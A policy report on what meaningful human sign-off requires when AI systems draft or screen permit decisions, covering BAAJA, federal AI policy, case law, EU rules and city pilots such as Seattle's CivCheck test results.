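# Human sign-off in AI-assisted permit review: what real oversight requires as applications rise

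## How permits are reviewed and where AI drafting fits

A permit is a government agency's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as filling a wetland, running a large boiler or building a nuclear reactor. The applicant submits plans and evidence, agency staff compare them with the rules, and an official signs a determination, the agency's decision to grant the permit, grant it with conditions, refuse it or return the application as incomplete. By 2025 some agencies had begun using AI systems for part of the reading and drafting, but an official still signs the determination. That official is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes before they harm an applicant or the environment, which requires being able to tell a good draft from a bad one.

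### One application from start to finish

A company that wants to fill two acres of wetland to build a warehouse needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act if federal law covers the wetland. Small fills can often go ahead under a nationwide permit, a standing approval for a class of minor work. Two acres is too much for most nationwide permits, so the company applies for an individual permit. Air permits, which state agencies mostly issue, go through much the same steps under other names.

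At intake, the Corps logs the forms, drawings and wetland survey and opens a file. A project manager then checks whether the application is complete, including whether it has a map of the wetland boundary and a plan to make up for the wetland lost. This check matters because legal deadlines often start only once an application is complete.

Staff must also decide how much study the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires. Under this law, federal agencies must examine the environmental effects of their actions before they act. The fullest study is an environmental impact statement, which covers a project's effects and the alternatives to it. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that an agency generally writes a shorter environmental assessment when it expects no significant impact or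 does not know how significant the effects are. It needs neither document if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. The warehouse would probably need an assessment.

Biologists and engineers then do the technical review. They check whether the boundary on the map is right, whether a less damaging site exists, and whether the company's compensation plan would replace what the fill destroys. If the file has gaps, they write to the company for more information, and the case waits for the answer. The Corps invites public comment soon after the application is complete, so comments arrive during this review. Many other permitting agencies wait until they have a draft permit. Either way, staff answer the comments, write a draft determination with conditions and reasons, and pass it to an official for signature. The company can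 then appeal a refusal, and opponents can challenge an approval in court.

### What the software can do and what binds the agency

An agentic AI system is a language model that plans and carries out several steps, such as searching files, using tools and revising a draft, without a prompt for each one. Given the warehouse file, it can do most of the desk work. It can list missing documents, compare the survey with public maps, find earlier permits for similar fills, draft the letter asking for more information, sort the comments by issue and write a first version of the determination. It cannot dig a hole at the edge of the site to check for wetland soil.

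Agencies often describe more modest uses. *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update* (Kock and Bowman, 2025) reported that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, were piloting an in-house generative AI tool on an application for a new enrichment facility and using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to research precedents and compare documents. Others expect AI to do more. *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*, a July 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Peter Bonner and colleagues, predicted that AI and other technologies will automate or assist both routine NEPA paperwork and the more technical judgment of whether a project qualifies for an exclusion.

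Federal agencies must soon have at least some software of this kind. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act calls for digital permitting tools, including automated project screening and analysis of public comments, and gives agencies 180 days from enactment, until June 1, 2027, to put them in place (Johansson, *BAAJA implementation*, 2026). Johansson also cautioned that automated screening does not show that the applicant's information was accurate, a limit that applies to every tool of this type.

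None of this output has legal force. The agency binds itself only when it issues a decision. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) to BAAJA defines an "authorization" as any permit, license, approval, finding or similar decision that a federal agency issues. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Presses Secretary Burgum on Staffing Cuts at Interior* (2026) describes an April 2026 hearing at which Senator Martin Heinrich told Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that six energy projects had been through the entire review and still had no permits, lacking only Burgum's signature. Burgum defended his department's right to review projects under its own procedures.

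Decisions made before the final signature also have consequences. Declaring the warehouse application complete may start a legal time limit, and deciding that the project needs no assessment removes a stage of study. Under BAAJA as introduced, the lead agency's decision on the level of review would also bind the other agencies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). An AI system that screens projects at intake can therefore shape the result before anyone reads a draft determination. If an agency's only human check comes at the end, it would not catch a screening mistake unless the signer redid the screening.

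This is why designers of such systems think in terms of gates, which are points in the workflow that a case cannot pass until a named person approves, changes or rejects the AI system's output. For the warehouse, the Corps might set gates after the completeness check, after the choice of environmental review and at the draft determination.

Suppose the draft accepts the company's plan to restore two acres of wetland upstream, but the reviewer knows that an earlier restoration on the same land failed. She rewrites the condition to require a different site. This is an override, which is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the AI system's draft or recommendation. An override can also replace a sound draft with a worse one. If she instead approves the draft unchanged, her signature looks the same whether she studied the file for a day or a minute.

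An escalation threshold is the rule or score that sends a case from routine review to fuller or more senior review. The Corps could escalate any fill above one acre, any case in which a wildlife agency objects, or any draft to which the AI system gives a low confidence score. Staff can measure acreage from the plans, but the confidence score comes from the system under review, so this trigger would miss a wrong draft that received a high score.

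### After the signature

An appeal can catch what the signer missed, but BAAJA has weakened that protection for federal permits. Congress passed the bill on December 1, 2026, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Opponents used to have up to six years to sue over a NEPA review, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval. Now they have 150 days, and the court can only send the review back for correction while the project may proceed. For projects whose comment period falls after December 3, only people who raised the issue in their comments can sue.

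The argument for these changes is that lawsuits delay projects. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute review of appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022, which found that agencies won 71 percent of the cases about energy projects, but that the lawsuits still delayed the average project in those cases by 3.9 years. If most suits fail and all of them delay projects by years, a shorter window looks reasonable.

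In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo on the bill as introduced, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) argued that agencies will have a strong incentive to put minimal effort into NEPA reviews, because a bad review no longer puts the project at risk. He conceded that the practical change is smaller than it sounds, since courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews. A court may also still halt a project early over a violation of another statute, which for the warehouse could include the Clean Water Act.

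Agencies also have less room to correct their mistakes. Johansson reported that, for fully permitted projects, BAAJA bars agencies from revoking, suspending or materially modifying the permits it covers, subject to exceptions. The effect will depend on how broadly agencies and courts read those exceptions. But a mistake the signer misses is now more likely to stay in the permit, which makes the check before signing more important.

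### Why reviewers have less time for each case

Several things can cut the time a reviewer has for a file, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others. People who worry about rubber-stamping usually talk about one of them, rising caseloads.

The loss of staff is the best documented of these. Federal roles that deal with permitting have fallen by 20 to 30 percent since the beginning of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even if the number of applications had not changed, each remaining person would have 25 to 43 percent more to handle. At the Interior Department, Heinrich put the loss at nearly 20 percent of all staff. Burgum replied that all of them had left voluntarily, and that the latest round included people in overstaffed areas such as communications and human resources. The Interior figure covers the whole department, including park employees,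 so it is a poor measure of how many permit reviewers are left.

Deadlines have tightened over the same period. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to set fixed limits of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions. The agency has applied the 12-month limit to the Hatch nuclear plant's license renewal and the 18-month limit to a new reactor project at Long Mott. Kock and Bowman reported that the NRC's new schedules were about 47 percent shorter on average than the old generic ones. Staff were aiming to cut a further 15 percent from the time and hours that similar reviews had taken.

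So far the NRC has coped, at least by its own measures. The six completed reviews listed on its *Licensing Efficiencies* page, last updated in December 2025, all finished one to nine months ahead of plan. The list covers time and cost but not errors, and it does not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as reusing the environmental information from one Kairos reactor application in the next.

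One of those other changes is that the NRC now has staff draft safety evaluations early in the review. This saves time, but it also means they write down a conclusion while evidence is still coming in. AI software that can produce such a draft on the first day would make this practice easier but also riskier, because every later reviewer would start from an answer that looks finished.

BAAJA extends fixed deadlines across federal permitting. Johansson reported that it gives agencies one year to decide complete applications that need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. The warehouse would probably be exempt from that deadline but subject to others in the law. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), the act sets a deadline for nearly every stage of NEPA review and attaches personal consequences to missing one. If the delay lasts long enough,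 the head of a key permitting agency cannot travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. Short staffing does not excuse a delay; exceptions cover only events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and long government shutdowns, and the agency must prove them by clear and convincing evidence. In the version Bookbinder analyzed, applicants could also enforce the deadlines in court, and senior career managers would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the delay.

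Combined with the new limits on lawsuits, these rules create lopsided incentives. An official who signs late can expect to face personal consequences soon. But if she signs a weak NEPA review on time, the most a court can do under that law is tell the agency to correct the review while construction continues.

Meanwhile, applications have become easier to write. Schramm (2026) warned in *Beyond the hype*, her slides for a May 2026 talk to environmental professionals, that agencies were already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations and generic text that was not about the site. She illustrated the last problem with a mock wetlands passage of four grammatical sentences that name no place, acreage or species. Schramm gave no counts and named no cases, so her slides are a practitioner's testimony that such documents exist, but they do not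 show how common they are.

Even a modest number would matter, because a model can invent a citation in a second, while a reviewer may need half an hour to establish that the article does not exist. The problem gets worse if the agency also uses AI to draft. Suppose the warehouse company's report cites a fictitious study of the restoration site, and the agency's system summarizes that report faithfully. A reviewer who compares the draft with the file will find that they match. She can catch the error only by going outside the file, to look for the cited study or check the site.

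The volume of comments may also grow. Schramm noted that AI tools can now search a full administrative record for contradictions and unsupported conclusions. Since opponents can sue only over issues they raised, they have good reason to search early and submit everything they find. Some of those comments will help the reviewer by identifying real errors, but she has to read them all to find the useful ones.

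It is less clear whether agencies are receiving more applications. AI makes applications easier to draft, which is a reason to expect more of them but doesn't show that more are arriving. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024, as Joule Post reported. But a request for a grid connection is not a permit application, and the queue can lengthen because fewer projects leave it as well as because more join. Yearly filings at particular permit offices, compared before and after AI writing tools became common, would be much better evidence. Without such figures, it seems safest for agencies to plan for rising volume without assuming it has already begun. The loss of staff and the shorter deadlines have already happened, but at the federal level. NEPA does not cover projects on private land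 that use private money and need only state and local approvals, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, and a county building office may face quite different pressures.

Spending less time per case does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, since a quick look might be enough if the AI drafts were nearly always right. The number of bad determinations depends on the draft error rate, which is the share of AI drafts that are wrong in a way that matters to the determination, and the detection rate, which is the share of those wrong drafts that reviewers catch before signing. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, reviewers who catch 40 let 10 bad determinations through, while reviewers who catch 5 let 45 through.

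The second group has come close to routine approval, which means signing without enough scrutiny to tell a wrong draft from a right one. Lack of time can cause this, and so can automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Automation bias could affect even a reviewer with plenty of time. Both groups would leave a complete set of signatures, so the signatures alone are weak evidence of oversight. The evidence has to show whether human sign-off changes the outcome when the draft is wrong.

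## What law and official policy require of the person who signs

Federal officials have never had to do all the work behind the decisions they sign. Biologists write the technical reviews, contractors write many of the environmental assessments, and the official who signs relies on both. The law on how far she may rely on others' work is decades old, and newer policies on AI add to it. Under most of these laws and policies, she is expected to understand the material and be free to reject it, but none sets a minimum time for her review.

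### When federal policy treats a tool as high-impact

The main policy on AI in federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

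Under the OMB memo, an agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and offer affected individuals an appeal where appropriate. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the impact assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk of the tool as a whole. For the person who signs each permit, the memo contains little more than a general duty on agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" and to provide a fail-safe when practicable. OMB did not define suitable oversight, set a review time, limit caseloads or require the reviewer to look at anything beyond the AI's output.

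Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices or stop using the AI. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The pilot exemption matters in permitting because agencies are still testing many of their tools. For example, the NRC's in-house system was a pilot when Kock and Bowman described it.

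An environmental permit may not fall within the definition. The memo's list of protected interests includes human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and "an individual or entity's" access to critical government resources or services, so effects on a company can count. The list does not include the environment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Biden administration's 2024 memo, M-24-10, had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and the second included AI that could do significant environmental damage. Under the 2025 memo, an AI error that destroys two acres of marsh would have to qualify on other grounds, perhaps because the marsh protects a town from flooding.

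AI used in reactor licensing qualifies as high-impact much more easily. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions on the design or construction of equipment "that would pose a significant risk to safety if they failed." None of OMB's presumed high-impact categories explicitly covers environmental or land-use permits, but one covers the adjudication of requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits," which an agency could read to include permits.

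### Whether a tool that only drafts falls outside

OMB's memo says that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight," so having a person sign off at the end does not take a tool out of that category. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can contribute to a high-impact decision without being high-impact itself if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. An agency can therefore argue that its drafting tool is only a convenience and that the official's judgment is the basis for the decision.

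The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made this argument about a pilot in its Region 8 office, where generative AI summarizes public comments and drafts responses. According to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), EPA classified the pilot as not high-impact because it is not the "principal basis" for decisions. The only deployed tool that EPA classified as high-impact helps choose which large generators of hazardous waste to inspect. The agency also did not classify as high-impact a planned tool for extracting data from pesticide registration documents.

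EPA's view has some merit, because replies to comments often explain a decision that staff have reached on other grounds. But agencies also discover their mistakes by reading comments. Suppose that only a neighbor's comment mentions the failed restoration on the warehouse company's upstream site. If the AI files this under general opposition and drafts a polite reply, the reviewer may never learn of the failure, and the AI's summary will in effect have determined the decision.

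Whether a draft is a principal basis for a decision depends on how the reviewer uses it, regardless of what the agency put in its inventory. It is one if she skims the draft and signs, but not if she studies the file and uses the draft only to save typing. If an agency leaves a tool out of the high-impact category because a human reviews everything, it is assuming the oversight that the category is supposed to guarantee.

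The classification can also become wrong as caseloads grow, for example when a reviewer goes from ten drafts a week to forty. Under the memo, chief AI officers may revisit a classification at any time, and a change in the "conditions or context" of use counts as a significant modification if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact. A fourfold increase in caseload seems to qualify, although OMB did not give it as an example.

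When AI screens applications, its role is harder to describe as mere assistance. Saul Ewing (2025) described a House bill, H.R. 4503, under which AI would help draft impact statements with human oversight. The bill would also allow AI to help determine whether an application is complete and whether a categorical exclusion applies. An official who accepts the AI's answer on an exclusion has no long document to edit, and so has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

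The high-impact label also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually, but for certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial products, they need only certify that they have them. A permit writer's use of a general office assistant for drafting may therefore not appear as a separate entry in the public inventory.

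Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted another 110 systems that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies had decided were not. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have been honest corrections. When an agency decides that a use in a presumed category is not high-impact, it must document the decision and publish a summary of its reasons. It doesn't have to do either for a permit-drafting tool that fits none of the categories.

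EPA has its own rule for staff. Its chief information officer, Carter Farmer, said that a human must review everything the agency's new staff AI tool does, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy*. Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Evidence Plan Seeks to Review Use of AI in Permitting* (2026) reported that EPA also plans to study how it can better use AI in permitting decisions, so the question of human review may soon become more pressing.

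### What Interior asks of its own officials

On September 17, 2025, Secretary Burgum signed an order on AI, *Leading Interior's Path to Artificial Intelligence Transformation*, for the Interior Department, whose bureaus approve drilling, mining and solar projects on public land. The order created a chief AI officer, according to Richards (2025) in *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*. It also requires a "human-in-the-loop," as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*.

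That officer, Jay McMaster, then set out in *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* how the department would comply with M-25-21. McMaster promised "meaningful human oversight" of all high-impact decisions, training for people who review AI systems, and protocols for when and how humans must step in. The department had not yet written the protocols. The plan sets no standard for how long a review should take or how many cases one person may handle.

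In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the Department of the Interior made more specific promises to explain how AI influences decisions and to keep audit trails good enough for accountability. But these promises cover high-impact uses, and the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* states that it currently has none. Meanwhile, the secretary's order credits AI with "streamlined environmental reviews," according to Beveridge & Diamond. Both statements can be true if Interior regards its tools as assistants and therefore not as high-impact. Systems that aren't high-impact still come under looser promises of "appropriate human oversight" and documented inputs and outputs.

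The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, are most exact about documents that other people write. They don't cover the warehouse, because the Corps belongs to the Army, but they would cover a solar farm on land that Interior manages. The solar company may write its own environmental assessment or impact statement if the responsible official agrees, but she "must independently evaluate and approve each such analysis before the bureau may use it." The company must hand over the supporting studies, surveys and technical reports, certify that the materials are complete, and disclose any financial interest in the outcome. The official can ask for more information or drop the company's document at any time. If her bureau lacks the expertise to check it, she can turn to another bureau or a cooperating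 agency, and she must document the review.

Applicants and their contractors "may not prepare decision documents, including records of decision." When the bureau hires its own contractor, the official remains responsible for the adequacy of the contractor's environmental documents and must briefly record her evaluation of them.

The provisions on contractors and applicants do not mention AI. The official has the same duties whether the solar company uses a consultant or a language model to write its assessment. If the bureau's own AI system writes the assessment, however, there is no outside author, and those provisions do not require a separate evaluation. The ban on outsiders writing decision documents also does not cover the agency's own software. The official is still responsible for the result under NEPA, but she has less explicit instructions for checking the work of the bureau's AI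 system than for checking a consultant's.

The rule also lets an official rely on another agency's finding that a categorical exclusion applies if the two actions are substantially the same. She must document that she did so, but she need not repeat the check for extraordinary circumstances that would rule out the exclusion. A screening error by a person or software could therefore pass through both agencies after only one review.

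### What courts will examine

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court considered whether an official could sign an order without considering the evidence himself. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards in 1933. The dealers sued, alleging that he had read none of the evidence and knew only what his employees had told him. The Court held that, if this was true, he had not given them the "full hearing" that the statute required. It wrote that "the one who decides must hear," meaning that the officer who made the decision had to consider the evidence, although subordinates could take, sift and analyze it.

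An AI system that sorts and summarizes the file fits the subordinate's role fairly well. An official who sees only the summary is in the position the dealers described. However, most permit decisions do not involve the kind of trial-like hearing the stockyards law required, so *Morgan* applies to them more as a principle than as a set of steps.

The Court's later rulings in the case offer less help to anyone hoping to enforce that principle. The Secretary testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get the gist, read the briefs, and signed, with a few changes, findings that his department had drafted. In 1938 the Court threw out his order because the dealers had never had a fair chance to learn of the government's proposals and answer them. It declined to judge how well he had studied the record, and in a 1941 decision it said that he should never have had to answer questions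 about his review of it.

Courts usually don't let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision, because they presume that officials did their jobs properly. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to let vitamin makers question a Food and Drug commissioner who had signed complex regulations within two weeks of taking office. The Supreme Court allowed such questioning in some cases in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), but where the agency has made formal findings, challengers must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Evidence that an official quickly signed a long AI draft would probably not meet that standard.

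Courts examine the agency's explanation for its decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, an agency that denies an application must usually give the applicant, whether a company or an individual, a brief statement of its grounds. A court can set aside a permit decision as arbitrary, whether the agency granted or refused the permit. The agency must show that it examined the relevant data and that its choice follows from the facts, and it cannot later defend the decision with reasons it did not rely on at the time.

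The duty to give reasons covers some of what *Morgan* does not. An official who has to explain how the soil survey supports the permit conditions may discover that it does not. But the duty worked partly because writing such an explanation took effort and knowledge of the file. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for either outcome in seconds, so well-written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be that anyone weighed the case.

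Judges have also become more deferential in NEPA cases. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the government for not studying the effects of more drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed. In a passage quoted by the Department of the Interior, the Court said that "courts should defer to agencies' decisions about where to draw the line" on indirect effects and on other projects. The ruling left the agency's other legal duties in place, including those under the Clean Water Act.

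Such deference assumes that someone at the agency decided what the study should cover. If the scope came from an AI draft that no one questioned, a challenger could argue that there was no expert judgment to defer to. Beveridge & Diamond considered it an open question whether courts will defer to decisions that rely on AI, and advised companies to make sure the file records the human part of the decision. Law professor Bridget Dooling, quoted in the National Law Review, called a "human in the loop" "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public." For now, the challenger would struggle to prove her case, because she would have to show that nobody exercised judgment, and the *Morgan* line of cases stops her from asking the official.

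### Why European rules mostly miss company permits

The European Union's AI Act goes into much more detail about the reviewer. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of "automation bias," interpret the system's output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support."

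Most permit offices will not have to comply, because building and environmental permits are not among the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III. The list does include AI for examining visa and residence permit applications, and AI for deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits. It covers safety components in the operation of power and water networks, but not permits to build those networks. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people, an exception that makers of drafting tools would have reason to claim.

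The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the original date is no longer reliable. Neither date affects a permit office whose system falls outside Annex III.

Under data protection law, who is applying matters more than the type of permit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A homeowner applying to build an extension could invoke the right, but the warehouse company could not, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. A neighbor could not easily invoke it over the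 company's permit either, because the decision has to concern the person who complains.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 only if the oversight is more than a "token gesture." The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice widened what counts as an automated decision in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. It argued that only the banks made decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse the loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it.

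This is a better way to judge whether a drafting tool matters than the one EPA appears to have used, because it depends on what the human usually does with the output. It may not apply to much of permitting, because SCHUFA was predicting how a person would behave, and a draft that compares a building plan with a zoning code makes no such prediction. A permit office could still apply the reasoning by checking how often its officials depart from the AI's recommendations. A low rate would be a reason to investigate whether they are rubber-stamping, though it could also mean that the recommendations are good.

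Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not specify how much a reviewer must read or how long she must spend, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Like the GDPR, the Act protects individuals, so it gives no right to human review to a developer that applies as a company.

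OMB's memo defines high-impact AI to include effects on an "individual or entity," but it requires an appeal only for "individuals." A company therefore has to rely on the ordinary permit appeal.

### A working test for a meaningful signature

Together, these texts suggest that a reviewer needs five things for her signature to be meaningful: information, time, competence, authority to refuse, and a record showing that she used them. The rules most directly support the need for information, competence and authority to refuse. They also support the need for a record, although most of the records they require describe the system or the decision rather than what the reviewer did. The need for time is an inference from the fact that she cannot use the other four without it.

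| Text | Information | Time | Competence | Authority to refuse | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21, high-impact uses | How to interpret the output | None | Training | "Intervention," undefined | Documentation of the system |
| McMaster's plan for Interior, high-impact uses | Not specified | None | Training for reviewers | Protocols still to come | Traceability of AI use |
| Department of the Interior rule, applicants' documents | Supporting studies and data | None | Help from other agencies | May reject the document | Written evaluation |
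| *Morgan* and the duty to give reasons | The evidence | None | Not specified | Assumed | Reasons for the decision |
| EU AI Act, listed uses | The system's limits and output | None | Required | Required | System logs |
| EU guidelines on Article 22, individuals | All relevant data | None | Required | Required | Degree of human involvement |

For the warehouse, information means the soil data, the wetland survey, the comments and the studies the company cites, as well as the AI's draft. A summary by the same system cannot replace them. Competence means that the person who signs can read a wetland survey or get help from somebody who can. She should also know what this language model tends to get wrong, though she does not need to be an expert in such models.

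A reviewer's authority to refuse has to be usable. The texts give her that authority without protecting her from the consequences of using it. Each rejection may require a memo to her supervisor, while approval takes one click. The deadlines in BAAJA add to the pressure, because a rejected draft can make the agency late.

The record should show which documents the signing official opened, what she checked outside the draft, and what she changed or why she changed nothing. The Interior Department's rule on applicants' documents comes closest to requiring this, but a one-line statement that the official evaluated the document might satisfy it. If the AI system also writes that statement, it is little evidence that the official did so.

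Suppose the Corps gave one reviewer 60 AI drafts a week. In a 40-hour week, she would have 40 minutes for each, including time to review the survey and comments and make any call to a biologist. If she had the whole file, the right training and full power to reject a draft, and the software logged her every click, the agency could still argue reasonably that it met the requirements in every row of the table.

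The general wording arguably covers time and staffing already. Oversight that leaves no time to read is hardly "suitable" or "meaningful," and "necessary support" under the AI Act could well include enough staff. A court or an inspector general could use this wording against an agency in an extreme case. It is much less useful to a reviewer in routine cases, because it gives her no figure to cite if she asks for another day with a file and her supervisor points to the decision deadline. But a single minimum would be hard to write for cases that range from a private dock to an open-pit mine.

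## Sign-off points in permit systems in use and in proposal

The law lets agencies decide how an official checks an AI system's work, so what the official's signature means depends largely on how the agency sets up the software. The official reviewing the warehouse application might open the file to find a list of missing documents, or a finished environmental assessment that needs only her approval.

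Most of the tools in use or being tested at permit offices only screen applications before a person reviews them. A few tools draft documents that the decision will rely on. As publicly described, none of the tools in use makes the determination itself, although one proposal for nuclear licensing comes close to having a tool do so.

| System | What the AI produces | What the official sees | What the official signs |
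|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle building plans (tested in 2025) | Pass or fail on each check | The plans, then the AI's results | The usual permit decision |
| Denver building plans (in use) | A partly filled application and a report | The plans and the report | The usual permit decision |
| Los Angeles County building plans (pilot) | A list of code problems | The plans and the list | The usual permit decision |
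| Virginia environmental permits (near launch) | A completeness check that cites the code | The application and the results | The usual permit decision |
| PermitAI, for federal environmental reviews | Sorted comments, draft text, possible exclusions | The draft and its sources | Whatever the agency decides |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission chatbot (in use) | Answers drawn from agency documents | The answer to her own question | Nothing at this step |
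| Regulatory Context Protocol (proposal) | Questions, answers and draft formal requests | A summary, with the full log available | Each legally binding act |

### Screening before a reviewer opens the file

Seattle tested a screening tool called CivCheck on building plans between March and October 2025. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, the tool uses AI to turn drawings and forms into structured data, then checks it against fixed rules, such as a minimum stairway width. In regular use, applicants would run the checks themselves and fix what they could before submitting. City staff would then review the application as they do now.

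Under this arrangement, a person reviews the plan after CivCheck does and before the permit is issued. An applicant whose plan is wrongly failed will notice and complain. If CivCheck wrongly passes a plan, the reviewer can still catch the mistake, as long as she doesn't check less closely because the plan passed.

Denver began using CivCheck in April 2026. Staff receive an AI-generated report with each completed application, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). Applicants can change any field the AI has filled in, so the first person to correct its work has an interest in getting the permit. Human reviewers still evaluate the final plans, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America's Housing Permits*.

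Los Angeles County launched a pilot of a different product, Archistar's eCheck, in July 2025 to speed up rebuilding after its wildfires. According to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Work Before the Work*, when a plan fails, the reviewer starts with a list of specific problems instead of an unmarked submission. The list saves time but also directs the reviewer's attention. In Seattle's focus group, staff raised the risk that reviewers would look only at the items on a checklist.

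The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality has built a similar check for environmental permits. StateTech's *Virginia DEQ Uses AI to Speed Environmental Permit Reviews* (2026) explains that the software compares an application with a standard checklist for its permit type, color-codes the results and cites the section of the code that the application fails to meet. If the warehouse were in Virginia, on a wetland that federal law no longer covered, its application might go through this check. The agency expects many more wetland cases as federal rules change, and plans to handle them without adding staff. The software might give biologists more time to check whether the wetland surveys are right, or the extra applications might take up the time it saves.

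Minnesota's Pollution Control Agency plans to use AI closer to the permit decision. Its complex air permits took a median of nearly 600 days, almost four times its goal. In early 2025 it secured $780,000 from a state fund to apply AI to emissions modeling data, public comments and "permit risk determination." The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Build the Infrastructure Before You Deploy* praises the agency for having to explain, before it got the money, how it would oversee the tool, who would be accountable and what would happen when the tool was wrong. The paper does not give the agency's answers, which matter most for the risk determination. If staff use that determination to decide how closely to examine an application, it becomes an escalation threshold, and a mistake could send a dangerous permit to the lightest review.

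### What Seattle learned from its test

Seattle published unusually detailed results for CivCheck, which ran 34 completeness checks on 29 applications that staff had already screened. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting the applications, but the checks didn't cover 35 of them. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55, or 87 percent.

The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (2026) told the public that CivCheck's completeness checks were "87% accurate." That figure is easy to misread because CivCheck found only 53 percent of the problems that staff had found. An applicant who passed its checks could easily be rejected for something else.

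The software also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey that staff had used their discretion to waive. One project was on a steep site, which would normally need a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. An official who deferred to the software would have made that applicant pay for an unnecessary survey.

The city tested CivCheck's zoning and building code checks on another 57 applications. Reviewers did their normal reviews first and then looked at CivCheck's results, which matched theirs in 91.7 percent of 1,262 checks. CivCheck passed something reviewers wanted corrected in 6.4 percent of the checks and flagged something they had approved in 1.9 percent.

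The 6.4 percent sounds low partly because it is a share of all 1,262 checks, including those on parts of the plans that had nothing wrong with them. It works out to about 81 missed corrections. CivCheck missed nearly two-thirds of the problems if 126 checks really called for a correction, and about one-fifth if 379 did. An agency deciding how far to trust the tool needs to know which is closer to the truth, and it cannot work that out from the agreement rate.

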